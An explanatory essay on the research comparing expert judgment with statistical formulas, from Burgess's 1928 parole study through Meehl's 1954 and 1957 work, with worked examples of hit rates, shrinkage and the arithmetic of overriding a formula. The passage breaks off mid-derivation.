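# Clinical versus Actuarial Prediction and What It Implies for AI Decision Aids

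## What is compared: expert judgment and formulas

Clinical and actuarial prediction are two ways of forecasting how a case will turn out, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, a student will pass, or a patient will survive. In clinical prediction an expert studies the file and reaches a conclusion, while in actuarial prediction a clerk can put a few facts from the file into a formula. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early results and reported that the formula usually equals or beats the expert, a pattern that has held up in the much larger literature since. These comparisons matter beyond psychology because courts, hospitals and employers now buy software that makes such forecasts, and some doctors consult language models about their cases.

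### Collecting facts and combining them

To make a prediction, someone first collects facts by reading the file, giving a test, interviewing the person or looking at a tissue sample. A person or a formula then combines those facts into one prediction, and the dispute concerns only this second step. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the choice as one between two ways of handling the same data. People can think the evidence over, often in a case conference, or run it through an explicit procedure such as an equation, a table or a computer program.

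Clinical and actuarial prediction differ in how they combine information, not in the kind of information they use. A psychologist who forms an impression from a patient's scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, is combining test scores in the head. A parole board that looks up an offender's life history in a table of delinquency rates is combining biographical facts by rule. Subjective judgments can also go into a formula. Grove and Meehl would admit a nurse's chart note that a patient is "withdrawn", and Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, would even admit an interviewer's rating of how much he or she liked the candidate, provided someone checks whether the rating predicts anything.

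One study that Meehl reviewed separates rating the factors in a case from combining them into a prediction. Skilled readers of case files rated several fairly complex factors from an initial interview, and a crude index of those ratings correlated 0.62 with ratings of "movement", roughly the person's progress (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The same readers also predicted progress directly from the same interviews. According to the excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, those direct predictions had no validity, and the three readers did not agree with one another. Their ratings contained useful information, but they could not combine it into a valid prediction themselves.

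The line between collecting and combining information is less sharp than this suggests. A doctor's note that a patient looks ill could be treated as a fact to enter in the formula, but the doctor may have already combined colour, posture and breathing into a small prediction. Dawes and colleagues raise this problem for all such overall impressions and leave it unresolved, because nearly all the numbers in a formula already depend on someone's judgment. Even a grade average, which looks objective, pools the subjective judgments of many teachers. Dawes and colleagues advise entering the impression as one more variable and testing how much it improves the prediction.

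The two methods can disagree about a single case. Some professionals say they use both and see no contest, and over a career they may well use both. But Grove and Meehl give the example of an equation that predicts success in dental school for an applicant whom the dean's committee, with the same facts, expects to do poorly. The school must either admit or reject him, so it cannot follow both predictions.

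### Clinical, mechanical and actuarial

In clinical prediction, a person combines the facts of a case in their head. The name comes from psychology clinics, but loan officers and parole board members predict this way too.

Mechanical prediction is prediction by a fixed rule. Its defining property, according to Vrieze's lecture notes *Clinstix* (2016), is that the same input always leads to the same outcome. A caseworker who raises a computer's score because of something in the file has therefore made a clinical prediction, since a colleague with the same score and file might have changed it differently or left it alone. The rule can be very simple. The mechanical methods in Grove and Meehl's review range from a fixed and perhaps arbitrary cutoff on a single variable, through unweighted sums and regression equations, to pattern-recognition programs.

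Actuarial prediction, also called statistical prediction, is mechanical prediction whose rule is based on recorded outcomes of past cases, as an insurer's life table is based on recorded deaths. A rule can be mechanical without being actuarial. If a programmer interviews a veteran admissions officer and turns forty of the officer's rules of thumb into software, the software is mechanical because it always gives the same answer to the same application. It is not actuarial, because nobody has checked the rules against how admitted students did, and it will consistently repeat any errors in the officer's opinions. A formula that a statistician fits to the officer's past decisions without looking at the students' results is also mechanical but not actuarial.

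Many writers, including Vrieze, use "mechanical", "actuarial" and "statistical" interchangeably, which can mislead readers of the evidence. Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies, of which only eight clearly favoured the expert. These studies tested mechanical prediction in the wide sense, and some of the formulas in them were not based on recorded outcomes.

### Five students and a formula

An invented example illustrates the measures researchers use to score predictions. A college wants to predict which students will pass their first year. It has two predictors, the student's school grade and entrance test score, each out of 10. The dean adds them and predicts a pass if the sum is 11 or more.

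| Student | School grade | Entrance test | Sum | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 16 | pass | passed |
| B | 6 | 8 | 14 | pass | passed |
| C | 5 | 7 | 12 | pass | failed |
| D | 6 | 4 | 10 | fail | failed |
| E | 4 | 4 | 8 | fail | failed |

The hit rate is the share of predictions that turn out correct. The dean got four out of five, or 80%, but three of the five failed, so predicting failure for everybody would have scored 60% without reading any applications. Similarly, in a Pennsylvania parole study that Dawes and colleagues describe, about a quarter of the parolees failed within a year. Predicting success for every parolee there would give a hit rate of about 75% without distinguishing one from another.

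The validity coefficient is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, and it measures the ability to tell cases apart. To compute it for the dean's sums, we code a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The sums average 12, and the five students are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 away from that average. The outcomes average 0.4, and the students are 0.6, 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4 away. Multiplying each pair of distances and adding the products gives 2.4 + 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 + 1.6 = 6. We divide this by the square root of 40 × 1.2 (the two sums of squared distances), which is about 6.93, and get 0.87. This is much higher than we should expect in practice. Dawes and colleagues note that, for outcomes in human lives, even the best statistical models mostly reach no more than 0.3 or 0.4.

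The dean then raises the cut-off from 11 to 13 to correct the only miss, Student C, and the hit rate on these five students rises to 100%. The next year, five new students have the same sums of 16, 14, 12, 10 and 8. This time the students with 16 and 12 pass and the other three fail. The new cut-off gets three of the five right, while the old one would have got four. The validity coefficient, which is calculated from the sums and does not depend on the cut-off, falls from 0.87 to 0.58.

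The dean overfitted the rule by adjusting it to an accident of one small group. Cross-validation means testing a formula on cases that weren't used to build it, as happened here with the second intake. The drop in accuracy on new cases is called shrinkage, and it also occurs in real studies. The case readers' index from Meehl's book correlated 0.62 with progress in the group used to develop it, but 0.52 in a new group of 47.

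A fresh sample is the most direct protection, but Dawes and colleagues accept others. A builder can give every predictor the same weight in advance, so that there are no weights to overfit, or can use a sample so large that accidents wash out. There are also corrections on paper. In its simplest form the Wherry–Lord formula estimates how well a regression equation will do on new cases:

corrected R² = (R² − k/(n − 1)) / (1 − k/(n − 1))

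R² is the square of the equation's correlation in the original sample, k is the number of predictors, n is the number of cases, and k/(n − 1) is the R² expected from chance alone. A regression on the dean's five students weights the two predictors equally, so its R² is 0.87 squared, or 0.75. With two predictors and five cases, the R² expected from chance is 0.5. The corrected R² is also 0.5, which gives a correlation of about 0.71 instead of 0.87. If the dean had found the same R² with 101 students, the chance term would be 0.02 and the corrected correlation 0.86. An equation with four predictors can usually fit any five students perfectly, whatever their results.

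Cross-validation tests a formula on a new sample from the same population, here the same college in a later year. It does not test whether the formula would work at a different college, a question Grove and Meehl call validity generalization. Moving the formula to a different college reduces its accuracy further.

### The rules of a fair comparison

Meehl's 1954 book set rules for comparing experts with formulas, and Dawes and colleagues single out two as the most important. The expert and the formula must predict from the same data, and overfitting must not inflate the formula's accuracy. In practice, the second rule means testing the formula on new cases or using one of the substitutes above.

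Breaking these rules tends to bias the comparison in opposite directions. Testing a formula on the same cases used to set its weights inflates its score. Meehl conceded that some of the studies in his review had this fault, but he pointed out that only seven of the studies with several predictors had used efficient methods to find their weights. The other eight had relied on somebody's judgment or another crude method, which put the formula at a disadvantage. Unequal data, on the other hand, has mostly favoured the expert. In a majority of the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the expert had all the data used in the formula and more.

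The expert and the formula must also predict the same cases. Experts sometimes decline to make a prediction. If a psychiatrist may "reserve judgment" on the doubtful patients while the formula has to classify all of them, the psychiatrist's hit rate is based on the easier patients. Grove and Meehl excluded such comparisons unless the undecided category clearly meant "maybe". When it did, they scored the answers as yes, maybe and no on a three-point scale and correlated that scale with the outcome.

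### Who had which facts

Few real studies give the expert and the formula exactly the same data, so much of the comparison depends on how the two sets of data relate. Dawes and colleagues distinguish four relations, one of which can run in either direction.

| Relation | If the formula does better | If the expert does better |
|---|---|---|
| Identical facts | Combining by rule works better | Combining in the head works better |
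| Expert has all the formula's facts and more | Strong result for the formula | Unclear: the extra facts may explain it |
| Formula has all the expert's facts and more | Unclear: the extra facts may explain it | Strong result for the expert |
| Overlapping: each side has some private facts | Unclear | Unclear |
| No facts in common | Unclear | Unclear |

When the expert and the formula have the same facts, a researcher can interpret the result whichever one does better. When their facts differ, the interpretation depends on which side the difference favored. Often the expert has extra facts. Assuming these did not make the expert's predictions worse, a formula that beats the expert would also have won if both had used only the shared facts, and a formula that ties would have done at least as well as the expert.

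The argument assumes that more information does not make an expert worse. Dawes and colleagues mention that irrelevant data can distract people. If it does, an expert who read only the relevant page might have matched the formula, and the study overstates the formula's advantage when both use the same facts. This hardly matters to an institution choosing between the formula and its experts as they actually work, because its experts will go on reading the whole file. It matters more to a psychologist who wants to know how well people combine a given set of facts.

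When an expert has more information than a formula and predicts better, this is little evidence about which of them combines information better. Dawes and colleagues discuss a study of critically ill patients in which a hospital specialist predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a formula that scores the severity of illness. The specialist had seen the patient, taken a history and done a physical examination, and may have learned something useful that the formula did not include. With that information added, the formula might have matched or beaten the specialist. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to hospital discharge better than such judgments, though this does not prove that APACHE-II did worse because it lacked bedside information.

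The reverse arrangement, in which the formula uses more facts than the expert has, would give experts their best chance of an impressive win. Neither Dawes and colleagues nor Grove and Meehl found a study that used it. Dawes and colleagues think this is probably because people value experts partly for noticing things that no one thought to record.

Results are hardest to interpret when the expert and the formula have overlapping information. If the expert has x and y and the formula has y and z, the winner may have won because of a fact the other side lacked. Dawes and colleagues think the information overlapped in this way in a well-known comparison of doctors with a computer protocol for diagnosing heart attacks in patients with chest pain. Grove and Meehl left all such studies out of their count. Studies in which the two sides share no facts are rare, and they compare two bodies of evidence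 as much as two ways of combining evidence.

Dawes and colleagues advise researchers to give the expert and the formula the same facts as far as they can, though an exact match is often impossible. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, then usually fatal, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and also gave each slide an overall rating of severity. A statistical formula combined the nine ratings. The pathologists could also use anything they saw on the slides that the nine ratings missed. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, while the formula's predictions had a modest but real one. The unequal information doesn't weaken the conclusion that the formula predicted better, because it favored the pathologists.

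## 1928–1953: The first comparisons, in parole, psychiatry and college grades

In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published the earliest comparison of experts with a formula that Grove and Meehl know of. It concerned parole, the release of a prisoner under supervision before the sentence ends, and applied an idea from 1923. That year Sam Warner studied the files of 680 men from the Massachusetts Reformatory: 300 who kept their parole, 300 who broke it and 80 who never got it. He compared the groups on some sixty items, found mostly small differences, and concluded that the parole board had little or no information on which to base a decision. Hornell Hart replied the same year that small differences could be real and could add up. For example, 4% of the violators, but none of the 300 successful men, had reported that their mother had ever been arrested or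 jailed. Hart wanted to combine such clues into one score, so that a board could look up how often earlier men with the same score had broken parole. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, recounts the exchange and credits Burgess with the first use of such a score.

### Burgess's count of 21 factors

Burgess took the official files of 1,000 men paroled from each of three Illinois institutions, sorted the men by 21 factors, such as offence, criminal record and work record, and calculated the share of each subgroup who had violated parole. At Joliet prison, 28.4% of all the men had violated parole, compared with 44.4% of those who had never worked, 30.3% of casual workers, 24.3% of irregular workers and 12.2% of regular workers. A man earned a point for each factor on which his subgroup's violation rate was below the prison's average, so regular and irregular workers got a point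 for their work record. Each man's points were added up to give a score from 0 to 21.

| Points | Violated parole | Men at Joliet |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 1.5% | 68 |
| 14–15 | 2.2% | 140 |
| 13 | 8.8% | 91 |
| 12 | 15.1% | 106 |
| 11 | 22.7% | 110 |
| 10 | 34.1% | 88 |
| 7–9 | 43.9% | 287 |
| 5–6 | 67.1% | 85 |
| 2–4 | 76.0% | 25 |

Prison psychiatrists had also classified men as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate or doubtful. To compare their predictions with the count, one has to choose a score above which the count predicts success. Meehl's 1954 book and Recht's *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) give different hit rates for the count because their figures reflect different cutoffs. In the Joliet table, a cutoff of seven points yields Meehl's figures, and a cutoff of ten yields Recht's.

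| Predictor | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Count, success from 7 points | 76% | 69% |
| Count, success from 10 points | 86% | 51% |

With the cutoff at ten, the count matches or beats both psychiatrists in both columns. It also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists put an unknown number in the doubtful group. Meehl thought it "quite safe to favor the statistical method" for that reason.

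The result is less impressive when we combine the two kinds of prediction. The count correctly predicts the outcome for about 72% of the Joliet men with the cut at ten and about 76% with the cut at seven, but predicting success for everybody would also have been right for about 72%. The count was more useful for ranking the men. A board that could release only some of them would have done far better choosing from the top of the table than from the bottom.

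Burgess's way of setting the points is also a problem. Grove and Meehl write that expert opinion decided which factors counted as favourable, and they conclude that shrinkage on new cases would be negligible. But Vold, who wrote three years after Burgess and followed his method, describes the points as coming from the violation rates of the same men whom Burgess then scored. Burgess therefore tested the count on the same outcomes he had used to set its points. This gave the count an advantage over the psychiatrists, though probably a small one, given 1,000 men and equal points for every factor.

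Later accounts also disagree about the size of the study. Meehl's book gives 1,000 cases, and Recht repeats the figure. Grove and Meehl corrected it to 3,000 and attributed the error to the 1,000 cases from each prison. Vold confirms the correction, as does Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), a review of the field's first thirty years. The full study therefore had 3,000 cases, but the hit rates above are based on the 1,000 men from Joliet. Grove and Meehl mention three psychiatrists, while Meehl's book and Recht mention two. Two is more likely, since Meehl's book and Recht both give separate percentages for two psychiatrists and no account gives any for a third.

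### What happened to the parole tables

Illinois began using parole prediction tables in 1933. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) told the American Prison Association that when a case came up, a sociologist and actuary gave the parole board a statement of the man's statistical chances. The tables, which were forerunners of the risk scores courts use today, soon ran into problems.

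One of the 21 factors was "social type", with subgroups that included hobo, ne'er-do-well, drunkard, gangster and farm boy. Vold pointed out that one man could be several of these at once and that a second reader would probably not sort 1,000 files as Burgess had. Assigning the points therefore took judgment, even though adding them was mechanical. The outcome records covered only the official parole period, so they cannot support Recht's claim that only one of the 68 top-scoring men ever offended again.

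The tables then went out of date. Michael Hakeem checked a 1938 Illinois table against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found that they violated less often than it predicted, by about 13 percent on average. Lloyd Ohlin found the same drift among 8,013 men paroled from 1936 to 1944. He devised a yearly correction that used each group's violations in the first year on parole to estimate its five-year total, which brought the predicted rates reasonably close to the real ones. A corrected table could still fail to make fewer errors than predicting the same outcome for everyone from the overall rate. Schuessler reports that the gain over such a prediction was usually modest, averaging a 16% reduction in errors across 22 published tables.

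In 1934 Ferris Laune asked several Illinois inmates for their hunches about how 150 fellow prisoners would do on parole, on the theory that people who know a man well notice things his file leaves out. By 1950 researchers could check the hunches for 110 of the prisoners. The inmates were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, and neither did much better than predictions based only on the overall violation rate. Schuessler blamed the available facts, which did not sharply separate violators from the rest, rather than the actuarial method.

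### Wittman's prognosis scale

Psychiatrists are more used to predicting the outcome of treatment than of parole. In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Raters filled in its 30 items from the patient's social history and psychiatric examination. Some items were nearly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character, two personality types from psychoanalysis. Wittman weighted the items by judgment, based on how often earlier studies had mentioned them and how much importance those studies had given them.

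The hospital's psychiatrists gave their own prognosis at a conference before treatment began. After treatment, the staff met and placed each patient in one of five grades. Grove and Meehl took the results from a graph in Wittman's paper. The percentages are the shares of patients in each final grade that the scale and the psychiatrists had each predicted correctly.

| Outcome | Psychiatrists | Scale | Patients |
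|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |

Weighted by the number of patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Since 139 of the 343 patients did not improve, predicting "unimproved" for everyone would have been right 41% of the time, only slightly less often than the psychiatrists.

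This gap is much larger than the one in the parole study. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff who graded the outcomes knew what the psychiatrists had predicted, which would have pulled the grades toward the predictions, raised the psychiatrists' hit rate and narrowed the gap. If Wittman used these same patients to set the cutoffs that convert total scores into five grades, the scale's hit rates are too high, but that alone would hardly account for a difference of 36 percentage points.

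Most of the scale's 30 items were impressions of the sort psychiatrists form in their ordinary work. Like the case readers in Meehl's book, the psychiatrists were better at noticing relevant things about a patient than at combining them.

### Sarbin's clerk and counsellors

Sarbin's 1943 study gave the experts a large advantage in information. It covered 162 students, 73 men and 89 women, who entered the University of Minnesota's arts college in autumn 1939. A clerk predicted each student's first-quarter grade average by putting their high school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation. The equation came from an earlier group of students, so the study was a proper cross-validation.

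Five counsellors from the university's counselling bureau predicted the same grades on an eight-point scale. Four of them had doctorates, and all had considerable experience with students. They had the clerk's two numbers, a preliminary interviewer's notes, scores from additional tests of aptitude, achievement, vocational interests and personality, and an eight-page form on which the student described such things as hobbies, siblings and whether there was a quiet place to study at home. Each counsellor also interviewed the student before classes began.

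The excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* give two pairs of validity coefficients, 0.35 for the counsellors against 0.45 for the equation, and 0.69 against 0.70, but don't identify which pair is for the men and which is for the women. Grove and Meehl report that the equation tied with the counsellors for the women and explained an additional 8% of the variance in grades for the men. Squaring the first pair gives 0.12 and 0.20, a difference of 0.08, so the first pair must be the men's.

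Meehl's book reports no significant difference between the two methods, whereas Grove and Meehl call the difference for the men significant. The earlier reading is safer, because in a group of 73 a correlation of about 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.1, which is as large as the gap. Even a tie is a strong result for the equation, because the counsellors had everything the clerk had, and the interview, questionnaires and extra tests did not improve their predictions.

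Two similar studies in Meehl's book had much the same result. Melton had 14 counsellors, all graduate students in psychology or educational psychology, predict the first-year grades of 543 students right after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. Their average error was larger than that of a two-variable equation, partly because they overestimated the grades. Eleven of the 14 did worse than the equation, and three did better, but not significantly. At Harvard in 1936, Henry Chauncey compared an equation with three members of the freshman dean's office, who also read letters of recommendation and the student's reasons for coming to Harvard. All four validity coefficients were in the 0.60s, and the equation came second. The best official may really have been better than the equation, but 100 students were too few to tell.

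### Allport's objection

In 1942, between Wittman's study and Sarbin's, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to this kind of prediction altogether. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not therefore have an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, that delinquent is certain to offend again or certain not to, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. Psychological causation, he wrote in a passage Recht quotes, is "always personal and never actuarial".

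The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a medical version of this argument in 1952. He argued that if statistics cannot apply because each patient is unique, then the doctor's experience cannot apply either, because it too consists of what happened to other patients. A doctor who prefers a treatment has seen it work before, in two or three cases or in twenty. On this view, Allport's objection does not favour the expert, because it rules out any learning from past cases.

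Grove and Meehl reply with a game of Russian roulette. A dictator makes a prisoner choose between two revolvers, one with five of its six chambers loaded and the other with only one loaded. If the prisoner survives one shot, he goes free. Allport's reasoning applies to both revolvers, since the chamber that comes up will be either loaded or empty, and somebody who knew which could predict the result perfectly. But the prisoner doesn't know, and anyone who wants to live will take the revolver with one round. The odds matter to his choice even though he will make it only once.

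The revolver example is clear because anybody can count the chambers. A parole board has to estimate a man's odds from the records of other men, and the estimate depends on which men it picks. A Joliet prisoner might have an irregular work record and six points on Burgess's count. Among all the Joliet men, 28.4% violated parole, compared with 24.3% of those with irregular work records and 67.1% of those with five or six points. Statisticians call the problem of choosing the comparison group the reference class problem, and Grove and Meehl accept that it is a real difficulty.

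The third figure is the best of these for the board because it draws on all 21 factors, while the others draw on one or none. But narrowing the class further soon leaves too few men for a reliable rate. The lowest group on Burgess's table has only 25 men, so one man behaving differently would have changed its violation rate by four percentage points.

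## 1954–1957: Meehl's argument and the broken-leg exception

Paul Meehl had ties to both sides of the dispute between Allport and the statisticians. Recht writes that Freud's ideas drew Meehl to psychology in high school, and that he then studied at the University of Minnesota under behaviourists, who rejected Freud and wanted a strictly statistical science. He also worked as a psychotherapist. In 1947 he gave a series of lectures on the two ways of predicting. He turned them into a 149-page book, which he struggled to get published.

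Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) made a more careful claim than many later accounts suggest. His "thesis in a nutshell", which Sines (1970) quotes, was that there was no convincing reason to think formal rules and a clinician's creativity are equally suited to any given task, or that their relative effectiveness is the same across tasks. Recht sums up the book's answer as "statistical prediction would never be worse", but adds that Meehl considered only problems in which the outcomes come from a short list, such as whether a parolee will offend again, and the clinician and the formula use the same recorded facts.

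### What a clinician can do that a table cannot

Much of a therapist's work doesn't involve choosing from a short list of outcomes. A table can give the chance that a patient will drop out of treatment, but it can't suggest what the patient is avoiding or what to ask next. Recht reports that Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions like these. Meehl wrote in *Wanted—a Good Cookbook* (1956) that theory and observing his own thinking as a therapist had convinced him that clinicians have certain unique powers, which he attributed to the clinician being the same kind of creature as the client. He also thought plain prediction was a poor place to show them.

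In 1948 the psychoanalyst Theodor Reik described a session in which a patient lay silent for a long time, complained that a dentist had pulled her wisdom tooth the day before, and fell silent again. Then she remarked that a book in his bookcase was standing on its head. Reik asked why she hadn't told him about her abortion. She had in fact had an abortion and kept it secret.

No actuarial table could have produced Reik's guess, because nobody has recorded how often women who mention dentists and upside-down books have had abortions. Reik had to think of the hypothesis himself. Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice unusual details and pick out patterns in ways the statistical methods of his day could not.

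### Why the guesses still have to be counted

Meehl thought we could find out whether a clinician's guesses of a given kind are usually right without knowing how the clinician arrived at them. Once the clinician has made a definite guess, Meehl wrote in a passage that Recht quotes, "we can check up on him actuarially". Reik's story is about one success. If Reik made forty such leaps and was right about six, the story would be just as impressive, but a patient would be unwise to rely on his next leap.

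Checking a clinician's predictions against outcomes doesn't require any explanation from the clinician. Someone writes down each prediction before the outcome is known and later counts the correct ones. An intuition the clinician can't put into words gets the same credit as an equation that is right just as often.

Recht thinks agreeing to this test nearly settles the contest in advance. He divides people into groups with identical recorded facts. Suppose ten patients have identical files and seven recover. A fixed rule must make the same prediction for all ten, so the best rule predicts recovery and is right seven times. A clinician who knows that about 30% of such patients fail to recover might predict recovery for seven and failure for three. If nothing outside the files shows which three will fail, the clinician will be right 5.8 times on average (70% of seven plus 30% of three). The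 same holds for every group, so a rule that predicts each group's most common outcome has the highest average accuracy over all patients. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the way we score predictions determines which procedure is best.

The studies are still necessary, because the argument covers only the best possible rule for a given set of facts, and only when future cases resemble past ones. Burgess's count of 21 factors was not the best possible rule, since it gave every factor the same weight. And a clinician who has information the formula lacks can beat even the best rule. It took a study to show that Sarbin's counsellors, who had interviewed every student, still did no better than a clerk with two numbers.

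Recht's point does show that a hit rate leaves some things out, such as whether a patient felt listened to or whether a prisoner got a reason for the board's refusal. But if the claim is that the clinician predicts better, it is hard to see what else to count. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a review with the same title as the book, judged that nobody had significantly improved on Meehl's analysis since 1954. Grove had written with Meehl and was hardly neutral, but he singled out the same step that troubles critics, the use of group statistics for a single person.

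### About twenty studies, and then 27

Meehl found 16 to 20 studies comparing the two methods, depending on how strictly one selects them. In all but one, the formula predicted about as well as the clinicians or better. He called this a "brute fact", according to the excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, but he thought it was too early for the sweeping conclusion that Sarbin had drawn from it. All but one of the studies involved predicting success in school or training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

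Meehl also worried that the clinicians in these studies might not have been very good. One was a Bavarian physician about whom the published report gave no other details, and Meehl saw no reason to treat the man's guesses as a fair sample of psychiatric insight. Only five studies gave separate results for each clinician. The others reported an average, which could hide one or two people who regularly beat the formula.

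Some of Meehl's opponents therefore wanted to compare the formula with the best clinician in each study. Meehl doubted that this would change the results much, and he pointed out that the best performer in a small group may only be the luckiest. If 14 people each guess the results of 20 coin tosses, the chance that at least one of them gets 14 or more right is about 56%. That person would seem skilled, but should be expected to get only about 10 of the next 20 right. Researchers would have to follow the same clinicians over time to find out whether good ones stay good, which nobody had done.

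In 1957 Meehl published a short paper called *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* in the *Journal of Counseling Psychology*. The University of Minnesota's *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl* lists three reprints, the latest from 2006. By the time he wrote it he could count 27 studies:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 17 |
| About equal | 10 |
| Clinician better | 0 |

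The exception Meehl had reported in 1954 no longer counted as a win for the clinician. If the two methods were equally accurate and the 17 studies with a winner were independent, the formula would win all 17 about once in 131,000 tries. The real odds are less extreme because the studies shared designs and some tested a formula on the cases used to build it. A count of wins also doesn't measure the size of the formula's advantage.

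Meehl conceded that the studies probably didn't show clinicians at their best. But he thought that anyone who was sure the right kind of study would vindicate the clinician should now carry one out.

### Why "use both" does not settle a disagreement

Meehl's 1957 paper, "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?", starts with a case in which a formula predicts one outcome for a patient but the clinical staff, after discussing the case, expect the opposite. Meehl rejected "always" and "never" as answers to the question in his title. He also rejected the popular reply that a sensible clinician uses both methods.

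As with the dental school applicant, the staff can act on only one of the two predictions. A compromise doesn't avoid the choice, because someone still has to combine the formula's number with the clinician's opinion, either in their head or by a rule.

If a hospital follows the clinician whenever the clinician and the formula disagree, its hit rate will be the same as the clinician's and the formula adds nothing, while if it always follows the formula, it doesn't need the case conference. It can do better than both only by following the clinician in some disagreements and the formula in the rest, so it needs a way to decide which to follow in each case.

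### Professor X and the broken leg

Meehl illustrates a justified override with a sociologist who wants to predict whether Professor X will go to the movies tonight. An equation based on age, academic field and an introversion score gives a 90% chance that he will go. Then the family doctor reports that Professor X has just broken his leg, and no sensible sociologist would stick with the equation. Recht tells a version in which the man is called Professor Glotz and the 90% comes from his own habit of going to the movies on Fridays.

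The equation ignores broken legs because they are rare. The sociologist built it on 500 people and cross-validated it on another 250. None of the 750 had a broken leg, so there was no way to estimate how much weight to give one.

The sociologist still knows what a broken leg does because it belongs to a larger class of injuries that keep people at home, and going to the movies belongs to a larger class of activities that require moving about. People have seen a vast number of cases in both classes. So the override also rests on past cases, though not on the 750 in the sociologist's files.

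In a broken-leg case, a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out justifies overriding it. Professor X might have a broken leg, but he might also be on jury duty, snowed in or at his mother's funeral. Each of these is too rare for a formula to include, but together they may not be so rare, which is a good reason to keep a person in charge of the formula. The danger is that the person will treat too many cases as exceptions.

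Meehl listed four features that make the broken leg an easy case. They are clearest in comparison with his harder hypothetical case, about a patient called Jones. A formula gives Jones a 75% chance of responding to psychotherapy, but his psychologist expects him to quit because she thinks his politeness hides anger at anyone in authority.

| Question | Professor X's broken leg | The psychologist's view of Jones |
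|---|---|---|
| Can other people confirm the fact? | Yes, with an X-ray | Another psychologist might see only shyness |
| How well does it predict the outcome? | Almost perfectly, over a huge number of cases | Nobody has counted |
| Can other facts cancel its effect? | No, loving films doesn't help him walk | Possibly, since an angry patient may stay with a therapist he likes |
| What theory does the prediction need? | Basic physiology and mechanics | A disputed theory of personality |

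Most disagreements in a clinic are more like Jones's than like Professor X's.

The psychologist could be right about Jones's anger and still be wrong to override the formula. Suppose hidden anger occurs in 40% of patients who quit and 20% of those who respond to treatment, and is unrelated to the facts already in the formula. Because it is twice as common among those who quit, it halves Jones's odds of responding, from 3 to 1 (a 75% chance) to 1.5 to 1 (a 60% chance). The best prediction is still that he will respond.

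To reverse the prediction, the sign would have to be more than three times as common among the patients who quit. For Professor X, whose starting odds were 9 to 1, it would have to be more than nine times as common among people who stay at home, and a freshly broken leg easily meets that standard. Meehl and Albert Rosen had set out this kind of arithmetic in a 1955 paper on psychological tests, which showed that a valid sign can make predictions worse when one outcome is much more common than the other.

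### Probability without a frequency

Jones's psychologist might object that she never meant her confidence as a statistic. A detective who says the butler probably did it means that the evidence in this case points strongly to the butler, not that butlers often commit murder. Some philosophers, including Rudolf Carnap, accepted this as a second kind of probability, which measures how well the evidence supports a conclusion rather than a frequency.

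Meehl allowed that a psychologist may have a rational basis for her conclusion about Jones even though no table covers people like him. But a clinic has to decide whether to act on her conclusion, and she can feel just as confident when her reasoning is poor. If her strong convictions follow from good evidence, most of the predictions she makes with strong conviction should come true. We can check that by counting how many do, whatever kind of probability she had in mind.

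Meehl therefore proposed that clinicians record each prediction together with their confidence in it. After enough cases, the clinic can see how often the highly confident predictions were right. If those predictions proved right when they went against the formula, the clinic has grounds for letting clinicians override it when they are that confident. Until then, Meehl advised clinicians to use their heads over the formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. He added that clinicians would still use their heads for most decisions, because no formula existed for those decisions.

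A clinician's overall accuracy does not show whether she should override the formula, so the record has to count the cases where they disagree separately. Suppose a psychologist makes 100 highly confident predictions and 90 are correct. The formula may have made the same prediction as she did in 90 of the 100 cases, and she may have been right in 86 of those. She would then have been right in only four of the ten cases where she disagreed with it, and the clinic would have done better to follow the formula in all ten.

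In one of the studies in Meehl's book, Melton found that college counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to predict less accurately than the formula alone, though the difference was of borderline significance. Seeing the prediction did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones. Later experiments tested more thoroughly how clinicians perform when they can see a formula's prediction.

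### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a formula predicts whether each of 100 patients will relapse within a year of leaving hospital, and is right about 75 of them. A psychiatrist reviews the predictions and overrides k of them, and a share p of these overrides are correct.

Since each patient either relapses or doesn't, a correct override replaces a wrong prediction with a right one. There are kp of these. An incorrect override replaces a right prediction with a wrong one, and there are k(1 − p) of those. The number of correct predictions therefore changes by

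kp − k(1 − p) = k(2p − 1)

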